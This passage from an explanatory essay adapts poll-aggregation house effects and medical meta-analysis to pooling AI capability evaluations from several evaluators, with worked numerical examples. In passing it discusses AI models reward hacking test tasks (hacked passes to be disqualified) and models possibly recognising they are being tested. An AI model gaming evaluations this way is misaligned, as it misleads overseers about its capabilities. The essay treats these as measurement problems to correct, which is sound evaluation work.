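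When false passes are the only serious error, reviewers need to check only the passes. Suppose a program passes 300 of 500 runs, or 60%, and reviewers read 100 of those passes at random and find that 8 were hacked. The honest success rate is 60% × 0.92, or 55%, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. OpenAI recommends that evaluators say which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. With that information, an analyst can apply the same rule to every report before comparing the evaluators.

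## Estimate each evaluator's house effect from overlapping tests

Reconciling reports and correcting for budgets and graders will close some of the gaps between evaluators' results but leave others unexplained. If such a gap recurs whenever two evaluators test the same AI model, an analyst can estimate it as a house effect without knowing its cause. Opinion polling has had a method for this since 2005.

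### How Jackman separated voters from pollsters

In the months before the Australian election of October 2004, five organisations published polls that disagreed about who was winning. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Simon Jackman, 2005) analysed 66 of these polls, which drew on more than 72,000 interviews. The polls put the governing Coalition's share of the two-party vote anywhere from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the results of the previous 22 elections. Differences between polling firms accounted for about 41% of the variation.

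Jackman's statistical model has two equations. The first describes how true support drifts:

support today = support yesterday + a small random change

The second describes what each poll measures:

poll result = support on that day + the firm's house effect + sampling noise

In symbols, these are:

- αₜ ~ N(αₜ₋₁, ω²)
- yᵢ ~ N(αₜ + δⱼ, σᵢ²)

Here N(a, b²) is a bell curve with mean a and standard deviation b. Support on day t is αₜ, and its typical daily change is ω. Firm j took poll i on day t and got the result yᵢ, and the firm's house effect is δⱼ. The poll's standard error, σᵢ, depends mainly on the number of people interviewed.

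A computer estimates daily support, the five house effects and ω together. It can estimate about 120 unknowns from 66 polls because the first equation ties each day's support to that of neighbouring days, so a poll taken on Monday is also evidence about Tuesday. If every firm's numbers rise in the same week, the best explanation is that support rose, whereas a house effect best explains why one firm's numbers are always lower than those of others polling at about the same time.

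The polls alone can't show whether the low firm is too low or the others are too high. Jackman settled this by requiring his estimate of the Coalition's support over time to end at exactly its election result, 52.74% of the two-party vote. The table shows the house effects he found, in percentage points. The last column shows roughly what they would have been if he had instead assumed that the five effects averaged zero.

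| Organisation | Method | House effect | 95% interval | If the five averaged zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet, self-selected | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −3 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −2 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | 0 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 | +2 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 | +3 |

Jackman made that assumption in a version he wrote before the election. The result contradicted it, because the five firms had understated the Coalition's vote by an average of 2.8 points. Under the assumption, Galaxy, the most accurate firm, would have looked as biased as the internet poll, and the estimate for election day would have been close to a tie, although the Coalition won clearly. The differences between firms are the same in both columns, apart from rounding.

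### The same equation for AI evaluators

For AI evaluations, the second equation becomes:

score = model's ability + evaluator's house effect + noise

"Ability" means an AI model's true value on the target quantity. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't change from day to day, so we don't need an equation describing drift. But in Jackman's model, that equation also linked firms that polled on different days. No such equation links different AI models, so two evaluators must either have tested some of the same AI models or be connected through a chain of other evaluators whose tests overlap.

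In this invented example, three evaluators have each tested two of three models. The tests are large enough to ignore noise for now.

| Evaluator | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | – |
| B | – | 47% | 66% |
| C | 45% | – | 79% |

Averaging each column gives 42.5%, 51% and 72.5%, which puts model 2 ahead of model 1 by 8.5 points. But A, the only evaluator that tested both, found a gap of 15 points. The averages understate the gap because C, which gives high scores, tested model 1 but not model 2, while B, which gives low scores, tested model 2 but not model 1.

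The overlaps reveal how the evaluators differ:

1. A and B both tested model 2, and A's score was 8 points higher.
2. A and C both tested model 1, and C's score was 5 points higher.
3. So if A's house effect is a, B's is a − 8 and C's is a + 5.
4. If the three sum to zero, then 3a − 3 = 0, and a is 1.

The house effects are therefore +1 for A, −7 for B and +6 for C. Subtracting them from the scores puts the models at 39%, 54% and 73%, and the two evaluators of each model now agree exactly.

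Model 3 provides a check, because steps 1 and 2 imply that C should score it 13 points higher than B, and C did. Real results won't fit this neatly. If C had scored model 3 at 76%, the gap would have been 10 points. Least squares, the standard method for fitting such equations, would then spread the 3-point mismatch evenly over the three comparisons and give house effects of +1, −6 and +5. A small mismatch may be chance, but a large one suggests that at least one evaluator's house effect isn't constant. Without the third overlap, the analyst could still have estimated all three house effects but couldn't have checked them.

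### Overlap can't fix the level

Making the house effects sum to zero was an assumption, and other assumptions fit the scores just as well. An analyst who thinks C has the best setup could set C's house effect to zero and measure the others relative to C's.

| Assumption | House effects of A, B, C | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House effects sum to zero | +1, −7, +6 | 39% | 54% | 73% |
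| A is right | 0, −8, +5 | 40% | 55% | 74% |
| B is right | +8, 0, +13 | 32% | 47% | 66% |
| C is right | −5, −13, 0 | 45% | 60% | 79% |

The gaps between the models are 15 and 19 points in every row, but if a safety framework sets a threshold at 75%, model 3 crosses it only in the last row. More tests by the same three evaluators won't show whether model 3 crosses the threshold, because adding 6 points to every ability and subtracting 6 points from every house effect leaves every predicted score unchanged. Overlapping tests can only be used to estimate differences between models and between evaluators. Estimating the absolute level requires an anchor, which for polls is the election result.

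Making the house effects sum to zero is a convenient default, but it assumes the average evaluator is right. That's doubtful when the target is a model's best performance, because weak elicitation mostly lowers scores. The average evaluator's score is then probably too low, as the average Australian pollster's estimate was.

The same problem comes up when researchers combine benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, relying on the many models that were tested on several of the benchmarks. Its equation has a difficulty for each benchmark where the evaluator equation has a house effect. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, so the paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The estimated abilities are relative to that zero.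 They can be used to track how fast models improve, which was the paper's aim, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous.

To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted it into METR's time horizons. The length of those horizons depends on METR's uncertain estimates of how long its tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of progress is much better established than the level any model has reached.

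### Possible anchors for AI

One candidate is a deep reference evaluation, in which an evaluator with plenty of time, full access to the model and a large budget tests one or two models that others have already tested. Its results then serve as the baseline for measuring everyone's house effect. This would suit a case where the target is a model's best performance, because such an evaluator should have the smallest elicitation shortfall.

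A reference evaluation only works as an anchor if other evaluators can see its results and it includes tasks they also use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to non-public data but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment was also about how much AI speeds up research at the company, so even unredacted it wouldn't have produced a score to compare with other evaluators' benchmarks. Even with this access, METR couldn't say definitely whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

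Any error in the reference evaluation also shifts every other model's level by the same amount, so it's safer to give the reference a range than to treat it as exact. If C is the reference and might understate model 3's best performance by 0 to 8 points, model 3 lies between 79% and 87%. That whole range is above 75%, so the decision is the same anywhere within it. If the analyst can only say that C is within 8 points in either direction, the range is 71% to 87%, which includes 75% and leaves the decision unsettled.

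Evidence from real use is the closest thing evaluators have to an election result. If criminals use a model to break into a well-defended network, evaluators who concluded that it couldn't do so were wrong. But such evidence arrives late, and the absence of known attacks doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because it may only mean that nobody tried or nobody noticed.

Real work also differs from test tasks. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most valuable work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. It has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. An evaluator whose scores are higher than real-world success rates may therefore have measured its own target accurately. To use real-world success rates as an anchor, the analyst has to know how the test tasks relate to real ones, and this is usually unknown.

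Late evidence can still help with the next model. Jackman suggested using the house effects from one election to correct polls during the next campaign. Similarly, if a thorough investigation eventually establishes what an old model could do, the house effects measured on that model can help correct the first reports on its successor, as long as the evaluators haven't changed their methods.

A third possibility is to build the anchor. A developer could take a model that fails all of 100 tasks, train it to solve 60 of them, and give it to every evaluator without saying which 60. An evaluator that reports 52% would have a house effect of −8 points. There seems to be no published example of evaluators using a modified model as a shared anchor. Solutions a model has just learned in training may be much easier to draw out than a skill that depends on good tools and many steps. The test could then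 reveal a careless grader or a broken test computer but miss the elicitation shortfall that matters most. Training the model in a general skill instead of particular solutions might work better, but then nobody would know the true success rate exactly.

### Has anyone done this for AI evaluators?

No published study appears to apply Jackman's method to AI evaluators by estimating the models' abilities and the evaluators' house effects together. The closest published work compares developers' scores with independent ones.

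Epoch AI in effect used itself as the anchor when it compared scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It treated its own score for each model as the truth and checked whether the company's reported score differed. For eight companies, the differences ranged from −2.7 points for Mistral Large to +2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick, with an average of +0.7. Epoch acknowledges that the comparison would miss any systematic bias in its own evaluations. It also used only one model per company, so even a large difference could have been a quirk of that model rather than a house effect.

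SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers more benchmarks and finds a larger difference. Across 194 pairs of scores, developers' own results were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The project also gives an average difference for each developer. This is close to a house effect, but it is measured against the independent scores, and the project doesn't estimate the independent evaluators' own house effects.

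The 5-point figure may be unreliable. *How We Built This*, SPAR Research's methods page for the project, describes a difference of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts the main result. It also lists known problems, including a bias in which model versions were matched. The page is more useful as evidence that overlap is rare. The project started with about 7,700 scores from three sources and dropped most of them because only one source had measured the benchmark.

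### An evaluator with no overlap

Suppose a fourth evaluator, D, reports 70% for a model that nobody else has tested. The model's ability could be 70% with a house effect of zero for D, or 60% with a house effect of +10 points, and there is no way to calculate which is right. It would be a mistake to set D's house effect to zero just because it is unknown, since house effects of 6 or 7 points are common among the other three evaluators.

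A better approach is to assume that D is much like the other evaluators and widen its error bars to reflect their spread. Random-effects pooling rests on the same idea. When the house effects of A, B and C sum to zero, their standard deviation is 6.6 points. If D's chance error is 2.2 points, its total error is √(2.2² + 6.6²), or about 7 points. Three evaluators give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the total error may be even larger.

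Whole groups of evaluators can also be disconnected. If A, B and C test only American models while D and E test only Chinese ones, the analyst can compare models within each group but not across groups. One model tested by an evaluator from each group would connect them, but an error in either result would then affect every comparison between the groups.

### House effects that depend on the model or the subject

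The equation gives each evaluator one house effect for all models, but some of an evaluator's choices affect only some models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how two testing firms dealt with this. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its index. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

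Counting refusals as failures doesn't affect the score of a model that never refuses, but it could lower Fable 5's biology score by dozens of points. An analyst who estimated an evaluator's house effect from models that never refuse would barely correct Fable 5's score for this rule. Applying one scoring rule to every report before estimating house effects avoids the problem.

A developer's house effect can also change from model to model. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. For the later Claude Opus 4.1, their scores differed by only 1.7 points. Epoch believes that different settings caused the earlier gap, but couldn't identify which ones because evaluators often don't report their prompts. Subtracting 10 points from Anthropic's score for Opus 4.1, based on the earlier gap,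 would have made that score much less accurate.

An evaluator's house effect can also differ between subjects, as Singapore's did between maths and reading in the 2024 pilot. Estimating a separate house effect for each subject solves this, but only if the evaluators' tests overlap in every subject. If an evaluator shares ten coding results with others but no biology results, its house effect in biology is still unknown.

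House effects shrink near 0% and 100%, but this is easier to handle. The usual solution is to add the house effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A house effect of −0.4 in log-odds turns 50% into 40%, 90% into 86% and 5% into 3.4%. Jackman could work in plain percentages because support for the Coalition stayed near 50%, but AI models' success rates can lie anywhere from 0% to 100%.

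### Drift when an evaluator changes its method

Jackman contacted all five polling organisations to confirm that they hadn't changed their procedures during the campaign. But AI evaluators often change their procedures, because old tests become too easy for new models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes two changes made together. METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubling the number that would take a person eight hours or longer, and moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to UK AISI's Inspect. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

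To find out how much of this came from the software, METR compared five models on the old tasks under both systems.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

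When METR compared success rates task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. It concluded that Vivaria's harness had elicited slightly better performance from those two models, and that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the overall change.

METR before and after the change is best treated as two evaluators, linked by the models that have both old and new estimates. The link is too weak to convert the other 19 old results, because the new method raised some horizons by half and cut others by more than half, so no single conversion factor works. Retesting every model wasn't possible because some were no longer available and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the harness.

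The changes also shortened METR's estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2023, from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. A house effect distorts the differences between models if it varies with their ability, but not if it is constant.

Results can change even when the tests stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). Anyone who combined a figure published in February with one from April would have mixed two methods, even though the tests looked the same. In November METR revised its task collection again, adding some tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated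 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The evidence table should therefore record the versions of both the analysis and the test.

Pollsters have the same problem. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) lets a firm's house effect change on the date the firm began adding an online sample to its polls. This works when the date of the change is known and there are enough polls before and after it.

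Gradual drift is harder to detect. An evaluator that improves its harness a little every few months will report higher scores for each new model because both the models and the harness have improved. The evaluator can't separate these two causes unless it retests an old model, which it would need to do after every change to the harness. A model with downloadable weights is the best choice because no company can withdraw it.

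### How noisy the estimates are

The example ignored chance, but in practice house effects are estimated from differences between noisy scores. With one shared model and 500 tasks per evaluator, the difference has a chance error of about 3 points, as in the hacking example. Averaging the differences across five shared models reduces the error to about 1.4 points.

That calculation understates the error, because individual tests also have their own problems, such as a server that fails that week or a prompt that suits one model. If these add a typical error of 3 points to each score, the error in a difference based on one shared model rises to 5.3 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap between A and B in the example would then run from about −2 to 18 points.

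During the 2020 American presidential campaign, the statistician Andrew Gelman worked on a forecasting model that estimated pollsters' house effects, and he warned readers not to use the estimates to rate the pollsters. The estimates ranged from about 2 points towards Joe Biden to 3 points towards Donald Trump, and most were within 1 point of zero. They were very uncertain because many firms had published only a few polls and each poll had its own peculiarities. Averaging a firm's past deviations would have produced figures that looked precise but weren't. The estimates also applied only to that campaign, and the same polling methods might do better or worse in the next one.

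AI evaluators usually have even less overlap, so subtracting the whole estimated house effect is rarely sensible. Partial pooling works here as it does for graders, with zero as the group average. If B's estimated house effect is −7 points with a standard error of 5, and house effects in the group typically vary by about 4 points, the weight on B's own estimate is 4² ÷ (4² + 5²), or 0.39. The analyst should then raise B's scores by 2.7 points instead of 7. If more shared tests later reduce the standard error to 2 points and the estimate is still −7, the correction grows to 5.6 points.

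A small house effect doesn't make an evaluator good. When the three house effects sum to zero, A looks best with +1, but C's +6 may mean that C drew more out of the models. An analyst can subtract a steady house effect of +6, so it is less of a problem than one that averages zero but swings by 10 points from test to test, which the analyst can't correct.

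## Pool the results with meta-analysis

The scores that qualify for pooling will usually still differ after an analyst has reconciled the reports and corrected for budgets, graders and house effects. Meta-analysis combines these scores into a weighted average. Its two main versions rest on different assumptions about evaluators.

### Are the evaluators measuring the same rate?

The common-effect model assumes that they are, and that their scores differ only by chance:

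score = true rate + sampling noise

Each score gets a weight of 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, so a score with half the standard error counts four times as much. These are called inverse-variance weights. The pooled score and its standard error are:

- pooled score = Σ(weight × score) ÷ Σ(weight)
- standard error = 1 ÷ √Σ(weight)

No other weights would give a more precise average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in the Cochrane handbook chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*.

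The random-effects model assumes that each evaluator has its own true average for the model being tested:

score = average rate + evaluator's deviation + sampling noise

The deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ, the between-evaluator spread. The model treats the evaluators as a random sample from a larger group of possible evaluators and estimates that group's average. It also assumes that nobody could have predicted which evaluators would score higher.

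The weights become 1/(SE² + τ²), which makes them more equal. At a success rate of 50%, a test of 5,000 tasks gets 100 times the weight of a 50-task test under the common-effect model. With a τ of 4.7 points, the larger test gets only about three times the weight. More tasks make an evaluator's own average more precise, but they don't show how far that evaluator is from the others.

Four statistics describe the disagreement among k evaluators:

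- Q adds up the squared distances of the scores from the common-effect average, each multiplied by its weight. If the evaluators differ only by chance, Q should be around k − 1.
- I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q is the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain. If the result is negative, I² is zero.
- τ is the size of the real differences, in percentage points. When the standard errors are similar, τ² is roughly the variance of the scores minus the average squared standard error.
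- The 95% prediction interval is the range in which the true average of another, similar evaluator would probably lie. It is the pooled score ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the pooled score's standard error and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

For a decision about a threshold, τ is more useful than I² because it measures how much the evaluators differ. People often misread I² as the size of that disagreement, but I² also depends on how many tasks each evaluator runs. If τ is 1 point, I² is about 2% when each evaluator runs 50 tasks and 67% when each runs 5,000.

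Adding evaluators narrows the confidence interval for the group's average, but the prediction interval can stay wide because it includes the differences between evaluators. With 100 evaluators and a τ of 4.7, the confidence interval would be less than 1 point either way, but the prediction interval would still be about 9 points either way.

Random effects should be the default for AI evaluations, because evaluators' setups differ and those differences change scores. Deeks and colleagues advise against choosing the common-effect model just because Q looks unremarkable. With few studies, the test based on Q often misses real differences. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 medical reviews from Cochrane that hadn't used random effects and found potentially moderate or large differences between studies in 26 of them.

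### Three institutes and one reading test

The international pilot of 2024 included SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The US, UK and Singapore institutes gave it to the same model but deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
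|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions tuned to the test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes didn't define the ± values and gave none for Singapore. The calculation below assumes that they are standard errors and that Singapore's is 0.4.

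Under the common-effect model, the weights are 1/0.4² = 6.25 for Singapore and for the UK, and 1/0.3² = 11.1 for the US. The pooled score is:

(6.25 × 77.5 + 6.25 × 73.3 + 11.1 × 82.7) ÷ 23.6 = 78.8

Its standard error is 1/√23.6, or 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from 78.4 to 79.2. None of the three institutes got a score in that range. Q is about 369, whereas chance alone would give about 2, and I² is above 99%.

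Under the random-effects model, we estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error (0.1) from the variance of the three scores (22.2). This gives 22.1, so τ is 4.7 points. (An older formula, DerSimonian–Laird, gives 4.9.) The three weights are now almost equal.

| | Common effect | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight (Singapore, UK, US) | 26.5%, 26.5%, 47% | One third each |
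| Pooled score | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 95% interval | 78.4 to 79.2 | 66 to 90 |

The random-effects interval uses a multiplier of 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96, because three scores give only two degrees of freedom for estimating the spread. The prediction interval for a fourth evaluator's score is even wider, from 54 to 101, which goes past the maximum of 100. Repeating the calculation in log-odds keeps the interval below 100 and gives 47 to 93. Three scores are therefore very weak evidence of what a fourth evaluator would find.

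The random-effects result is the more defensible of the two, but it estimates an odd quantity, the model's average score with prompts from institutes like these. The three institutes also weren't interchangeable, because the US team had spent extra time improving its prompts for this test and could be expected to get the highest score.

If the target is the model's best performance, the US score of 82.7 is probably the best estimate, and the other two belong on a separate line as lower bounds. If the US team tuned its prompts on the questions it scored, 82.7 may be slightly too high, and a rerun on new questions would show by how much. If the target is performance with basic instructions, only the Singapore and UK scores qualify, and they average 75.4. The network found it useful to report how the scores varied across prompting strategies.

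Deeks and colleagues give a general reason for this caution. When studies differ because of bias, the random-effects average is right only if the biases push equally in both directions, which they consider unlikely. This is also unlikely in AI evaluations, because weak elicitation mostly lowers scores.

Both models also assume that the sampling errors are independent. If the institutes all used the same questions, the common-effect standard error of 0.2 would be too small even if the prompts had been identical.

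### When only two or three evaluators qualify

With so few scores, the pooled average is easy to calculate, but τ is nearly impossible to estimate reliably. In the invented hacking example, with its threshold of 60%, only the developer's 68% and the independent group's 64% qualified, each with a standard error of about 2.1 points. They average 66%. The estimate of τ is 1.9 points, but it is based only on the difference between those two scores.

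The Hartung–Knapp method allows for this uncertainty. It calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the scores and replaces 1.96 with a multiplier that depends on the number of evaluators: 12.7 for two, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. In the reading example, it produced the interval of 66 to 90, while the ordinary interval, which treats the estimate of τ as exact, would have been 73 to 83.

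Deeks and colleagues warn that with two or three studies, the ordinary interval is probably too narrow and the Hartung–Knapp interval may be far too wide. Cochrane recommends the Hartung–Knapp method for three or more studies if the estimate of τ is above zero, and the ordinary interval otherwise. When the estimate is zero, the Hartung–Knapp interval can be too narrow. For example, if the two evaluators had reported 66.0% and 66.2%, it would have been only 1.3 points either way, although sampling noise alone justifies about 3 points.

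A Bayesian analysis can improve on both by adding outside information about τ. Before seeing the scores, the analyst writes down how large the spread between such evaluators is likely to be, and the calculation averages over the plausible values. For example, a half-normal prior with a scale of 4 points gives a 68% chance that τ is below 4 and a 95% chance that it is below 8. The table compares the results of different treatments of τ for the same two scores.

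| Treatment of τ | 95% interval for the pooled rate |
|---|---|
| Assume it is zero (common effect) | 63% to 69% |
| Estimate it from the two scores, ordinary interval | 62% to 70% |
| Estimate it from the two scores, Hartung–Knapp | 41% to 91% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 4 points | 60% to 72% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 8 points | 56% to 76% |

Any report that pools so few results should include a sensitivity table like this one. The evidence favours a rate above 60% in every row, but the strength of that conclusion depends on an assumption about τ. If the analyst fixes τ at a single value, the interval stays above 60% as long as that value is below about 3.8 points.

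Medical statisticians can base the prior on the spread in thousands of earlier meta-analyses, but AI evaluators have only a few joint exercises to draw on. In the 2024 pilot, the standard deviation of the institutes' scores was 0.9 points on the maths test after debugging and 4.7 on the reading test. Long hacking tasks with tools leave more room for scores to differ than either test, so a prior scale of 4 points may be too small for them. An analyst who can't defend one prior over another should show the results under both.

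### Why regression can't explain the gap

If the random-effects interval is too wide to be useful, analysts usually try to explain why the studies' results differ. Meta-regression fits an equation that predicts each study's result from its features, such as the budget or the type of prompt. In medicine, for example, it can show that a drug works better at higher doses.

The reading test shows what goes wrong with three reports. Suppose the analyst records whether each institute gave worked examples and whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The equation is:

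score = 73.3 + 4.2 (if worked examples) + 9.4 (if step-by-step reasoning)

The regression reproduces all three scores exactly, but only because it has three unknowns and three results to fit. Most other pairs of features would have fitted equally well, including irrelevant ones. The 9.4 points also can't be the effect of step-by-step reasoning alone, because the US institute used detailed, tuned instructions as well.

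Five reports are little better. If two of the five share a feature that has no effect on scores, there is still a 1 in 10 chance that those two have the highest scores. An evidence table may have a dozen columns. If each contains an unrelated feature of this kind, there is a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that the two highest-scoring reports share at least one of them, so an analyst who searches the table for an explanation will usually find a false one.

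Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and suggest at least ten studies for each feature in the equation. It is better to rerun the test and change one feature at a time, which AI evaluators can do but medical reviewers usually can't. The UK institute could have added step-by-step reasoning to its own prompt and measured the effect directly.

### Ask experts to judge each report's bias

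*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) presents a method for studies with known faults of unknown size. Experts judge how far each fault may have moved the result and how unsure they are. The analyst then shifts the result by the expected amount and widens its error bars.

The experts first write down the target question and an ideal version of each study. A difference between the actual study and its ideal version causes internal bias, and a difference between the ideal version and the target question causes external bias. For an AI evaluation, a faulty grader would cause internal bias, and a deliberate $5 budget would cause external bias if the target question is about a $100 budget.

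For each bias, every expert then marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as not. The midpoint of this 67% range is the expected bias, and half its width is roughly one standard deviation. Turner and colleagues chose 67% instead of 95% because people are better at judging moderate certainty. When a bias grows with the effect, as with a wrong dose, they correct for it by multiplying instead of adding.

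After the budget correction, the first institute's score in the hacking example was 59%, with a standard error of 3.9 points. It stayed out of the pool because nobody had measured the effect of its basic harness. Suppose experts now judge that the basic harness lowered the score by somewhere between 2 and 10 points:

1. The expected bias is −6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.
2. The adjusted score is 59 + 6, or 65%.
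3. Its standard error is √(3.9² + 4²), or 5.6 points.

The experts also judge the other two reports. They suspect that the developer tuned its harness too closely to its own tasks and that the independent group ran short of time.

| Report | Score | 67% range for the bias | Adjusted score | Standard error before and after | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 68% | 0 to +4 | 66% | 2.1, 2.9 | 44% |
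| Independent group | 64% | −3 to +1 | 65% | 2.1, 2.9 | 44% |
| First institute, $100 | 59% | −10 to −2 | 65% | 3.9, 5.6 | 12% |

The adjusted scores agree so well that the estimate of τ is zero. The pooled rate is about 65%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 69%. If the experts had estimated the harness effect at 2 points instead of 6, with the same uncertainty, the pooled rate would have fallen by only half a point, because the wide error bars already limit the weight of the institute's result.

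A simpler method gives weaker studies less weight without adjusting their results. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry-based studies 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. This would be a poor choice for AI evaluations with weak elicitation, because a low score still pulls the average down even when it counts half as much.

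Turner and colleagues tried their method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was randomised, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. The British body that decides which treatments the health service should offer had based its guidance mainly on two of the studies it found. In an ordinary random-effects analysis of all eight, the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72% (95% interval 54% to 83%). After the adjustment for bias, the reduction was 75% (44% to 89%). The injection still appeared to work, but the evidence was much weaker than the ordinary analysis had suggested.

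Turner and colleagues defend using opinion in the calculation by arguing that reviewers already make stronger judgements when they exclude some studies and treat the rest as perfect. Expert ranges at least let others see and change those judgements. In their example, the four assessors' separate results were odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31, so the choice of assessor made little difference. But the assessors were also the paper's four authors, and people who work together may overlook the same problems.

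The reply works only if the experts' judgements have some relation to the truth. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* tested this by asking assessors which of two trials from the same meta-analysis was more biased. A statistical model had already identified one as the most biased trial in that meta-analysis and the other as the least, and the assessors' answers agreed with the model moderately well. This gives some support for using experts to rank reports by bias, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether a bias is 2 points or 10. Measurements are a better basis where they exist, because an expert who has seen how much a tuned harness helped on similar tasks will give a narrower and more reliable range than one who is guessing.

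Experts who know the scores can also adjust them until the scores agree. In the hacking example, an expert who had seen 68% and 64% might too readily believe in a harness effect of 6 points. Turner and colleagues want assessors to judge external biases without knowing the results, and internal ones too where possible. A τ of zero after adjustment is weak evidence that the experts were right, partly because wide error bars can hide a lot of disagreement. In the antibody example, the adjusted results were closer together than the originals, but the typical variance within each study had also almost tripled.

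The method also treats the studies' biases as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when several evaluators share a bias. Suppose the experts think all three hacking evaluations might be off by about 4 points in the same direction, for instance because the model recognised the tests. The standard error then rises from 1.9 points to √(1.9² + 4²), or 4.4, and the interval widens to 57–74%, which includes the 60% threshold.

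Turner and colleagues needed at least three hours to complete the checklist for each study, and each assessor then needed about two hours per study. At that rate, four assessors and four reports would take about 44 hours in total, which is not prohibitive. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues recommend that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance. This would also be wise when a company's release date depends on the result.

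### Sponsors and unpublished results

A pool contains only the results somebody chose to publish. Suppose a developer runs a weapons test four times, each time on 500 new tasks with a standard error of 2.2 points, and publishes only the lowest score. That score will be about 2.3 points too low on average, even though the developer ran every test properly.

Medical researchers have studied sponsors' influence for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-funded studies were more favourable to the products, and differences in study quality, as measured by standard checklists, didn't account for this. The review covered 75 papers, according to TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for transparency in medical research.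 Sponsors can influence results, for example, by how they frame the question or by selectively reporting favourable outcomes.

For AI evaluations, this means that a flawless evidence table doesn't rule out a sponsor's influence. A developer can describe its harness, budget and grader completely and still have chosen which tests to publish. The medical finding is a weaker guide to the direction of the bias, because drug companies nearly always want their product to look effective, whereas an AI company's incentives depend on the test. It therefore makes more sense to pool the results with and without the developers' own, and report both figures, than to apply a fixed discount to every developer's score.

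Medical reviewers have two main tools for detecting missing results. One is the funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should cluster near it, forming an upside-down funnel. If one lower corner is empty, small studies with unwelcome results may have gone unpublished.

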